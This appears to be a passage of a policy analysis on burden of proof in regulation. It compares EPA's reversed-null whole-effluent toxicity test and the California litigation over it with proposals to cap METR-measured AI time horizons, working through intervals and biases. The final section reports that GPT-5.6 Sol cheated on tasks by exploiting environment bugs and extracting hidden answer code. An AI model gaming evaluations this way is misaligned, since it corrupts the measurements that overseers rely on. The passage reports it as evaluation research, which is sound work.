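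Drug firms can collect the extra events by following patients for longer, but an AI developer would have to build new tasks and time skilled people on them. Ordinary use reveals little about a system's horizon, because nobody has timed skilled people on the same work. Liraglutide's final result came six years after approval, when doctors were still prescribing it. Developers often replace an AI system within months, so the second stage would need a short deadline. It would also work only for systems that the developer can withdraw, which excludes any model whose weights it has published.

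## Toxicity tests of waste water: reversing the burden of proof

Factories and sewage works in the United States need a permit to discharge waste water into rivers, lakes and the sea. Permits limit individual chemicals, but waste water that meets every limit can still be toxic, because chemicals can act in combination and regulators may not have recognised all the harmful ones. EPA therefore makes many permit holders test the whole waste water on living organisms. For years the null hypothesis of these tests was that the waste water was harmless. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) introduced a test with the null hypothesis that the waste water is harmful, and compared the two tests on the same data.

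In a whole-effluent test, a laboratory keeps some organisms in clean control water and others in water containing effluent, then compares how well they survive, grow or reproduce. One common test uses ten water fleas in each group, each in its own container, and counts their young over six to eight days. Permits usually depend on the comparison at the concentration the effluent reaches after mixing with the river. Acute tests measure deaths within four days, while chronic tests also measure less severe harm, such as slower growth or fewer young.

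Laboratories also have to check the organisms. A water-flea test is invalid if fewer than 80% of the control animals survive or if the survivors average fewer than 15 young. Laboratories routinely expose organisms to a known poison as a positive control.

### How the older test rewarded noise

The older test's null hypothesis was that organisms do at least as well, on average, in the effluent as in the control water. A permit holder failed only if the data rejected this at the 5% level. EPA gives two hypothetical examples. A precise test fails an effluent with a 5% effect about 60% of the time, although an effect that small might be acceptable, while an imprecise test passes an effluent with a 20% effect about 40% of the time. Permit holders that made their tests more precise were therefore at a disadvantage.

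### The reversed null hypothesis

The Test of Significant Toxicity (TST) adapts the approach that FDA uses for generic drugs. Let μT be the true average response in the effluent, such as the number of young per water flea, and μC the true average in the control water. The null hypothesis is that

μT ≤ b × μC,

where b is the fraction of the control response that separates acceptable from unacceptable effects. EPA set b at 0.75 for chronic tests and 0.80 for acute ones, so the permit holder has to show that the effluent reduces growth or reproduction by less than 25%, or survival in an acute test by less than 20%. The acute limit is stricter because the organisms die. As in a non-inferiority trial, the test is one-sided.

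The test statistic is

t = (mT − b × mC) / √(sT²/nT + b² × sC²/nC),

where m is the observed average in each group, s the standard deviation and n the number of replicates (separate containers of organisms). The control's variance is multiplied by b² because the test multiplies the control average by b. The effluent passes if t is above a critical value.

This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. About 28% of the 1,382 water-flea tests that EPA examined had clearly unequal variances. In simulations where the effluent group's variance was nine times the control group's, an ordinary t-test meant to have a 5% error rate passed effluents exactly at the limit 7.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for Welch's test.

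### The error rates EPA chose

FDA caps the consumer's risk for generics at 5%, but EPA allows up to 25%, depending on the organism. EPA wanted an effluent exactly at the limit to fail at least 75% of the time, and one with a 10% effect, which it considers negligible, to fail no more than 5% of the time when the test has average precision. It used data from about 2,000 tests and more than a million simulations to choose the lowest consumer's risk, starting at 5%, that met the second goal.

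| Test | b | Chance that an effluent exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic: sea urchin fertilisation, abalone larvae, giant kelp | 0.75 | 5% |
| Chronic: mysid shrimp | 0.75 | 15% |
| Chronic: water flea | 0.75 | 20% |
| Chronic: fathead minnow, green algae | 0.75 | 25% |
| Acute: survival of fish, water fleas and mysid shrimp | 0.80 | 10% |

The figures differ mainly because some tests are more precise. Abalone results vary little between containers, so EPA could keep the consumer's risk at 5% and still pass nearly all effluents with negligible effects. For water fleas, with a 5% consumer's risk, about 20% of effluents with a 10% effect would have failed even in tests of average precision.

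The 5% cap on false failures applies only to negligible effects. A water-flea test with average precision fails an effluent with a 20% effect about half the time, although 20% is within the 25% limit. With noisier data, the test fails about a quarter of effluents with a 10% effect.

### The same data under both tests

Suppose water fleas average 25 young in the control water and 21 in the effluent, a reduction of 16%. The standard deviation is 8 in both groups, higher than in about 85% of the control groups in EPA's data. The table shows what happens as the number of water fleas increases while the averages and standard deviations stay the same.

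| Water fleas per group | Older test: t (fails above) | Result | TST: t (passes above) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 (1.73) | passes | 0.71 (0.86) | fails |
| 20 | 1.58 (1.69) | passes | 1.01 (0.85) | passes |
| 30 | 1.94 (1.67) | fails | 1.23 (0.85) | passes |

With ten water fleas per group, the data show neither that the effluent is harmful nor that its effect is below 25%, so the permit holder passes the older test and fails the TST. With 30 per group, the data show that the effluent does some harm but that its effect is below 25%, so the permit holder fails the older test and passes the TST.

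Extra replicates also help a permit holder whose effluent is truly acceptable. If the true effect is 10% and the data are as noisy as in this example, going from 10 to 30 water fleas per group raises the chance of passing the TST from about 63% to 89%. Under the older test, the same increase raises the chance of failing from about 17% to 33%.

EPA found the same pattern when it simulated an acute test on fathead minnows. With a 10% effect and a 10% consumer's risk, increasing the number of containers per group from two to four cut the failure rate under the TST from 33% to 5%. At a 20% effect, which is the limit, about 90% of tests failed with either two or four containers.

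### What changed on real data

EPA then applied both methods to real effluent tests and grouped the results by observed effect. The "small effect" columns cover effects of 10–15% (5–15% for mysid shrimp).

| Organism | Small effect: failed older test | Small effect: failed TST | Effect over 25%: failed older test | Effect over 25%: failed TST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flea | 18.7% of 48 | 6.2% | 95.2% of 303 | 100% |
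| Fathead minnow | 98% of 58 | 0% | 100% of 136 | 100% |
| Mysid shrimp | 11.5% of 52 | 1.9% | 100% of 95 | 100% |
| Green algae | 67% of 25 | 0% | 98% of 97 | 100% |

The results for small effects support EPA's claim that the older test failed many effluents that the agency would consider acceptable. This is clearest for minnows, because their tests are precise enough to detect small effects.

The 100% figures in the last column are less informative because they follow from the formula. If the observed effect is more than 25%, the average in the effluent is below 0.75 times the control average, so t is negative and the effluent must fail the TST. The figures don't show how often effluents whose true effect is over the limit fail the test. For every organism except algae, EPA also left out the tests with the most variable control groups, where a reversed null hypothesis is most likely to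 fail a harmless effluent.

EPA compared the TST, which reverses the null hypothesis, with the older test on samples from California's rivers and other waters. The two gave the same result for 92.4% of 409 water-flea tests. Twenty-four samples (5.9%) failed only the TST, and all of them had observed effects over 25% that the older test had missed because the data were noisy. Seven (1.7%) failed only the older test, with effects below 15% and in one case as low as 7%. Switching to the TST therefore raised the share of failures from 21.5% to 25.7%. The change was modest because most samples were either clearly toxic or clearly not.

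### False failures

Dischargers object that the new test will fail acceptable effluents. Moore and Moore (2013) argue that the risk is greatest when the organisms vary a lot, and EPA's own simulations support this. The agency answers that permit holders can reduce the risk by using more replicates or improving their laboratory work.

Repeated testing makes the objection stronger. A generic drug needs to pass only one study, so repeated attempts help a bad copy, but a permit holder has to keep passing, so each new test is another chance of a false failure. Suppose a sewage works tests every month and its effluent has a 10% effect. If each test has a 5% chance of a false failure, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. If a noisy laboratory raises the chance per test to 25%, the chance over the year rises to 97%. But repetition also makes bad effluent easier to catch. An effluent exactly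 at the limit, with a 20% chance of passing each test, would pass four in a row only 0.16% of the time. EPA could therefore tolerate a high consumer's risk in a single test more easily than FDA could.

One remedy is to judge several tests together. California's policy limits the monthly median result, although some dischargers also face a daily limit. If a discharger fails only when at least two of three tests fail, a 5% chance of a false failure in each test gives a 0.7% chance overall, and a 25% chance gives 16%.

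As EPA does for groundwater under clean-up, US agencies presume a breach when they decide whether to release land and buildings that once held radioactive material. Their *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual* (MARSSIM) normally assumes that the remaining radioactivity is above the release limit, and the operator has to show that it is below. One of its methods, the sign test, counts the readings below the limit. If the median were exactly at the limit, each reading would have a 50% chance of falling below it, and 14 or more out of 20 would do so about 6% of the time. To keep the error rate within 5%, the operator therefore needs at least 15 of the 20 below the limit. The presumption of a breach is easier to defend for a site with a known history of contamination than for a sewage works that may have passed its toxicity tests for years.

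### The legal dispute in California

EPA presented the TST as an option and stated that its document could not bind states or permit holders. EPA (2024) still described the test as optional in an online training course, but California made it compulsory.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2025), California began revising its toxicity rules in 2003, proposed the TST in 2011, and adopted it in December 2020. The state adopted the policy again in October 2021 after a court ruling on a separate matter. The policy required laboratories to keep using EPA's approved methods for the experiments but to analyse the results with the TST. Laboratories also had to report the size of the effect as well as whether the effluent passed.

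Sewage agencies challenged the policy in state and federal courts. In a federal complaint, CVCWA (2023), an association of dischargers in California's Central Valley, argued that EPA had promoted the TST in regulation despite the disclaimer in its guidance. In the state case, the dischargers argued that the TST was not an approved method under federal law and differed from the approved ones in several ways. In its 2010 document, by contrast, EPA describes the TST as only a different way to analyse the data, which leaves the approved methods unchanged.

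The distinction matters because federal rules forbid laboratories to modify the approved methods for measuring whole-effluent toxicity. The rules class this toxicity as a method-defined analyte, meaning that it has no definition apart from the test. A chemical's concentration, by contrast, can be measured in several ways and the results compared.

A state trial court upheld the policy. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision. It ruled that California could not use the TST to measure toxicity under federal discharge permits, but upheld the state's adoption of the rest of the policy. The question was whether federal law allowed the method, so the court did not rule on the statistics.

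In the latest recorded step, the California Supreme Court agreed on 12 November 2025 to review the case. According to *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd*, a page on the case by the law firm GMSR, the court limited its review to whether adopting the TST violates the federal regulations and how much weight courts should give to EPA's and the state's interpretations of those regulations.

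States may set stricter discharge limits than the federal ones but not weaker ones. This rule does not settle the matter either, because the TST is stricter than the older test when data are noisy and more lenient when they are precise. Seven of the California samples would have failed the older test and passed the TST.

A limit on time horizons could lead to a similar dispute, because an AI system's measured horizon also depends on the task suite and on the method used to fit success rates to task lengths. If a law set a four-hour limit without specifying the null hypothesis, and a regulator later required developers to prove that their systems were below it, developers could argue that the regulator had changed the law. The legislature could avoid this by specifying in the law the null hypothesis, the error rate, and who may update the task suite.

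## METR's time horizons tested against a four-hour limit

METR publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon, so a regulator could apply an upper-limit test to the published figures. With a four-hour limit, the null hypothesis is that a system's horizon is 240 minutes or longer, and the system passes if the upper bound of its interval is below 240 minutes. The number of systems that could pass depends mostly on the width of the intervals, which results from METR's estimation method.

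### How METR estimates a horizon

The current suite has 228 tasks. According to a March 2026 note by METR on its statistical model, 66 are short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar problems, with one to 20 tasks in each.

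METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically make about four attempts at a task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, while an ordinary average would be five. METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no usable times, for example when too few people succeeded. Measured times are missing most often for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

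The AI system then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's human time, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. METR picks the values of h and β that fit the results best. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

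Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly the slope that METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The system would succeed on 84% of 15-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks.

METR gets its interval from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on the particular data by resampling the data many times. In each round, a computer picks families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. METR reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

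The interval therefore describes how far the estimate might move if METR had built a different suite of the same kind. A law could instead define the horizon by one fixed suite, much as US federal rules define the toxicity of waste water by the test method. The intervals would be narrower because they would reflect only chance variation between attempts. But the developer's proof would apply only to those 228 tasks, and estimates can change a lot when the tasks change. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

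The intervals are wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With the slope above, systems with horizons of two, four and eight hours solve 40%, 50% and 60% of four-hour tasks. Telling them apart requires knowing the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, which takes about 96 independent tasks of that length. Running the same task again adds little, because a system that solves a task once usually solves it every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

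METR has had far fewer tasks than that near the limit. A December 2025 forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the older suite. The logistic curve makes up for the shortage by also using results on much shorter and longer tasks, but this works only if the curve has roughly the right shape. Without the curve, a developer with 14 four-hour tasks would have to show that its system solves fewer than half of such tasks. At a 5% error rate, the system would have to solve three or fewer of the 14. A system with a two-hour horizon would solve so few only about 12% of the time.

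### Six systems against the limit

The first five rows of the table use the estimates that METR published with the current suite in January 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May.

| System | Estimate (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Presumed-below rule | Presumed-above rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | passes | passes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 | passes | passes |
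| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | passes | passes |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | passes | fails |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | passes | fails |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | 510–3,300 | fails | fails |

Using 95% intervals sets the consumer's risk at 2.5%, as in a non-inferiority trial. Raising that risk to 5% would lower the upper bound to about 420 minutes for GPT-5 and 640 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which would not change either verdict.

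The estimates for the two undecided systems fall on opposite sides of the limit. GPT-5's estimate is 26 minutes under it, but if its true horizon were exactly four hours, METR would still get an estimate that low about 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate is 80 minutes over, but the data are compatible with a true horizon under three hours. METR's earlier estimate for it, on the older suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Under simple acceptance, GPT-5 would pass and Claude Opus 4.5 would fail, although their intervals overlap for most of their length.

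On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first five intervals predate this correction. If both ends of each interval fell by 20%, GPT-5's upper bound would be 384 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's interval would run from 136 to 583 minutes, so both would still be undecided. The error tended to make weaker systems' horizons too short, so correcting it could raise them. But o3's upper bound would have to rise by 19% to reach the limit, and the correction changed earlier models' horizons less than those of recent models.

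Claude Mythos Preview fails the four-hour limit because the lower bound on its time horizon, 8.5 hours, is more than twice as long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, so the estimate is doubtful. The conclusion that the system exceeds the limit is more reliable, because the suite contains tasks of eight hours or more, and a system with a horizon under four hours should fail most of them.

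Some systems are so close to the limit that details of the test determine whether they pass. METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the older tasks with both its old and new testing software. With the old software, the estimate was 122 minutes and the upper bound was 247, so the system would have failed by seven minutes at a 2.5% error rate. At 5%, the upper bound would have been about 220 minutes and the system would have passed. With the new software, the estimate was 164 minutes and the upper bound was 437, and the system would have failed at either error rate. METR attributes only a small share of the changes between its two sets of estimates to the software, so much of the gap may be chance variation between runs. A developer that could choose which run to submit would have an advantage. FDA addresses the same problem in drug testing by requiring disclosure of every bioequivalence study.

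The result also depends on how human times are averaged. METR's January note estimates that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the task times by about 25%. If the horizons grew by the same proportion, o3's upper bound would rise from 201 minutes to about 251, and o3 would fail. Neither average is wrong, so a law would have to specify which one to use. The interval does not account for this choice, or for similar choices about which curve to fit and how to handle cheating.

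### How far below the limit a system has to be

A developer that plans to submit a system needs to know its chance of passing. METR describes its intervals as often "a factor of 2 in both directions", from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The calculation follows the one for heart-safety trials:

1. On the log scale, a factor of two is 0.693. In a 95% interval this distance is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.354.
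2. At a 5% consumer's risk, the system passes if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit.
3. Estimates scatter around the true horizon. For an 80% chance of an estimate that low, the true horizon has to be another 0.842 standard errors down.
4. The total is 2.487 × 0.354, or 0.879. Converted back from logs, the true horizon can be at most about 41% of the limit.

For a four-hour limit, 41% is about 1 hour 40 minutes. If horizons double every four months, a developer's systems take about five months to get from there to four hours, so the developer gives up roughly that much progress to prove compliance. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which would make the gap about five and a half months or just under four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the method's original paper, estimated a slower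 doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, the gap would be nearly nine months.

The figures change considerably with precision. The last column is based on the assumption that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

| 95% interval, each way | True horizon for an 80% chance of passing | Months of progress below the limit | Tasks needed, compared with a factor of 2 |
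|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1 h | 8 | 0.4 times |
| Factor of 2 | 1 h 40 min | 5 | the same |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2 h 24 min | 3 | 2.9 times |
| Factor of 1.25 | 3 h 1 min | 1.6 | 9.6 times |

A factor of two is slightly pessimistic for systems well inside the limit. The upper bound for o3 is 1.66 times its estimate, and with that precision a system would need a true horizon of at most about 2 hours 6 minutes. Intervals widen as systems approach the longest tasks in the suite, which are scarce. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate after METR added more long tasks.

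These intervals are far too wide for the generic-drug test. If a regulator wanted a new system's horizon to be within 80–125% of a reference value, the top of the acceptance interval would be only 1.56 times its bottom. For an interval that extends a factor of two each way, that ratio is 4. Even as a 90% interval, its ratio would be 3.2, so it could not fit within the acceptance interval wherever it was centred. None of METR's published intervals in the table of six systems comes close. The narrowest, o3's, has a ratio of 2.7.

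A system whose estimate exactly matched the reference would pass only if the standard error were below 0.136, compared with 0.354 now. That would take about seven times as many tasks, or roughly 1,550. Giving a truly identical system an 80% chance of passing would take more than 20 times the current number. Comparing two systems on the same tasks would shrink the error bars, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different systems, but METR estimated in its January note that the error bars for such comparisons are only "a bit smaller".

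### Does the test lower the limit?

A developer could complain that the legislature set a four-hour limit and the statistical test in effect lowers it to 1 hour 40 minutes. The complaint has some merit, since with a factor-of-two interval a system with a true time horizon of two hours would pass only about 62% of the time.

The presumed-below rule also shifts the limit in practice, but upward. With the same interval and a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a system at the limit, a regulator has an 80% chance of proving a breach only when the true horizon reaches about 9 hours 40 minutes. Between 1 hour 40 minutes and 9 hours 40 minutes, then, neither side can count on proving its case. At four months per doubling, a developer's systems take about ten months to cross that range, and during that time the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

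Drug regulators already accept a gap between the nominal limit and the one firms have to aim for, for both generics and the QT interval. EPA made the gap smaller by accepting more risk. If a regulator allowed a system at four hours to pass 25% of the time, as EPA does for some chronic toxicity tests, a system with a true horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes would have an 80% chance of passing.

A legislature could also set a higher limit. For systems with a four-hour horizon to pass 80% of the time, the limit would have to be about 9 hours 40 minutes. A system with a six-hour horizon would then pass 38% of the time, and one with an eight-hour horizon 13%. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the legislature chose four hours. If it believes that serious danger starts there, it should keep the four-hour limit and accept that some systems below it will fail. If it means to allow four-hour systems,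 it should explicitly raise the limit.

The better remedy is a more precise test, which would not be very expensive by the standards of drug regulation. Narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.25 each way would take roughly 900 independent tasks of about four hours each, scaling up from the earlier figure of 96. If four people attempted each task, they would spend 14,400 hours, or about seven years of one person's full-time work. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost about $2.2 million, compared with an early estimate of $120–180 million for a heart-safety trial of a diabetes drug. This excludes designing the tasks, which may well cost more. In its January note, METR calls both constructing tasks and timing people "super expensive".

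But a developer can't just add tasks to METR's suite, since about 85% of it is private, and a developer that wrote or saw the tasks could train its system on them. The complaint about a lower limit is much stronger if the developer has the burden of proof but somebody else controls the precision of the estimate. A regulator could address this by commissioning the tasks and charging developers for them.

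### A limit of two months

Some people want a much higher limit than four hours. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the point at which OpenAI's safety policy would require the company to halt development because AI is speeding up AI research. One of the policy's two conditions is that AI cuts the time for a "generational" improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. The post's objections are that nobody has defined a generational improvement, that the condition would be met too late, and that OpenAI would be judging itself.

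The author instead proposes halting when METR's 50% horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, crosses two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The author concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but argues that making a concrete commitment in advance matters more.

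A rule would first have to define a month. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so two months is 334 hours. The post allows "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare" at a doubling time of 3.5 months. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a system would reach 334 hours in about 15 months. If two months meant 1,460 calendar hours, it would take about 23 months. A developer and a regulator could disagree by about eight months about when the limit applies before running any tests.

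The proposal also leaves open what happens if the interval includes two months. With a factor-of-two interval, a developer that had to prove compliance would want a true horizon of at most 139 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. A regulator that had to prove a breach could expect to succeed only if the true horizon were at least about 800 hours, or nearly five months.

Both calculations assume that somebody can measure horizons of that length, but nobody currently can. The longest task in METR's suite is under 30 hours, less than a tenth of the limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which predates Claude Mythos Preview, already described the suite as "nearly saturated" and called for longer tasks.

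A weaker system could still pass without any two-month tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a horizon assumes that success rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, so a system with a horizon of 334 hours or more must have a success rate of at least 50% on the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. If those tasks are independent and the system solves ten or fewer, the developer can reject the null hypothesis that its horizon is that long at the 5% level. US agencies use the same kind of counting for land with residual radioactivity.

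For a stronger system, the result would depend on extending the curve far past the data. Suppose a system solves 81% of 30-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon would be 334 hours, exactly at the limit. With a slope of 1, it would be 127 hours, well below the limit. Claude Mythos Preview would nominally pass, because the top of its interval is 55 hours, but that is longer than any task in the suite, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

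When Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend, they found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. A horizon can therefore jump from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern, and warn that there may be more flat or steep stretches. If tasks between 30 and 300 hours turned out to be about equally hard, a small improvement could take a system from well below the limit to well above it.

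So the regulator would need tasks of around two months, and timing people on them is slow and costly. With the earlier figures of 96 tasks and four attempts each, people would work about 128,000 hours, or 64 person-years, and the interval would still extend a factor of two each way. Expert estimates would be cheaper, but METR found that only about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It would also be hard to decide what counts as a two-month task. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. In its January note, METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or with none. It concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person.

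*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a project that METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI, presents evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take weeks. Its tasks could form part of a suite of longer tasks, but success on some coding tasks does not establish a 50% success rate across software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Without longer tasks, a regulator that had to prove a breach of a two-month limit could not soundly do so for any system, because even solving every task in the suite would show only that the system's horizon was longer than the tasks. If instead the developer had to prove compliance, and the regulator refused to rely on measurements above 16 hours, the halt would come at about a twentieth of the limit, some 15 months early by the post's doubling time. A regulator that wanted the halt to come at a two-month horizon would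 have to start building two-month tasks long before any system got close, since a person needs two months to attempt just one of them.

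## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol: uncertainty that the interval leaves out

An upper-limit test keeps the consumer's risk at 5% only if the confidence interval accounts for every large source of error. METR's interval accounts for the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts, because each round of its bootstrap resamples both. But every round fits the same kind of curve, uses the same human times for the tasks and follows the same rule for scoring cheating. If one of these is wrong, every round repeats the error, and the interval can be in the wrong place.

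### Claude Opus 4.6: twelve hours or five

METR's standard method gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because many of the human completion times for long tasks are guesses.

In its March 2026 note, METR kept the system's attempts and changed the assumptions.

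| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks gives a shorter horizon because of how METR fits its logistic curve. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, though such failures are almost impossible under that curve. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Giving every system the same slope reduces this distortion. It also gave the best predictions when METR fitted the curve without one family of tasks and then predicted the results for that family.

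Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a horizon by 5–10%. It lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of the research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, where the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

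Noise in the human times pushes long horizons upwards. If METR overestimates some task times and underestimates others, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately the overestimated ones. METR estimated the effect by adding noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out that removing the noise would lower the horizon by anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

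METR notes that reasonable alternatives to the standard method generally give estimates inside the published interval, and it still regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives lower the estimate, so the standard method probably overestimates the time horizon, making it harder for a developer to prove that its system is below the limit.

The same bias is a problem for a regulator that has to prove a breach. The standard interval starts at 5.3 hours, which shows that Opus 4.6 is above a four-hour limit. If both ends of the interval were scaled down in proportion to the last row of the table, it would run from about 2.4 to 29 hours, and the regulator could no longer prove a breach, though the developer still could not prove compliance.

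### Human times that may be too short

Other errors make horizons look too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task. If one person finishes in two hours and three others give up, the task counts as two hours long, though the others would probably have taken longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for this and other problems in the human times. The author is a pseudonymous forum writer and AI wrote nearly all the code, so the figures are provisional. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error could arise if, for instance, METR's testers were all unusually fast.

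The next table applies these changes to the upper bounds of the three systems that passed a four-hour (240-minute) limit in the previous section, assuming that each upper bound moves in proportion to the horizon.

| System | Published upper bound (minutes) | Interval 14% wider | Failed attempts counted | Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 106 | 115 | 136–156 | 244 |
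| Claude Opus 4 | 170 | 183 | 218–250 | 391 |
| o3 | 201 | 216 | 257–295 | 462 |

The wider interval changes no verdict. Counting failed attempts would make o3 fail and might make Claude Opus 4 fail. In the last column, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimate of one hour, narrowly fails. That column is hypothetical, and nobody has shown an error that large. But a larger sample of tasks would not reveal such an error, because every new task would have the same kind of human time.

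ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. Such errors therefore matter fairly little to forecasters interested in the trend, but they can change whether a system falls below a legal limit.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

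METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption in two new models, using results from 26 AI systems. In the simpler one, the success rate p on a task that takes people time t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t),

where α is the system's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's version makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve that can bend as long as it never falls.

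Their second statistical model comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time only partly predicts. It also allows tasks in the same family to be harder or easier together, and repeated attempts by one system to be alike.

To compare the models, they split the task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four and scored the predictions on 12 measures. Both new models beat the same-slope version of METR's method on all 12, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

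The main reason was the flat stretch mentioned earlier, between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Suppose a system solves 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its horizon is somewhere in between, but an error of two percentage points in its success rates could move the estimate to two minutes or to 30, depending on the direction of the error. For systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, the new models changed the estimates substantially, and some now fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Those intervals could not include this uncertainty because the bootstrap fitted a straight f every time.

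The flat stretch is well below four hours, so the correction probably matters little for a four-hour limit, though it would matter a great deal for a ten-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the new horizons were. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability well but be less reliable as numbers of hours. That would be fine for ranking systems, but a limit written in hours depends on the conversion being right.

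### GPT-5.6 Sol: how to score cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon with them excluded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns compare the results with hypothetical limits.

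| Cheating attempts | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Limit of 50 hours, developer must prove compliance | Limit of 10 hours, regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 | passes | passes |
| Removed | 71 | 13–11,400 | fails | fails |
| Counted as successes | over 270 | none given | fails | almost certainly fails |

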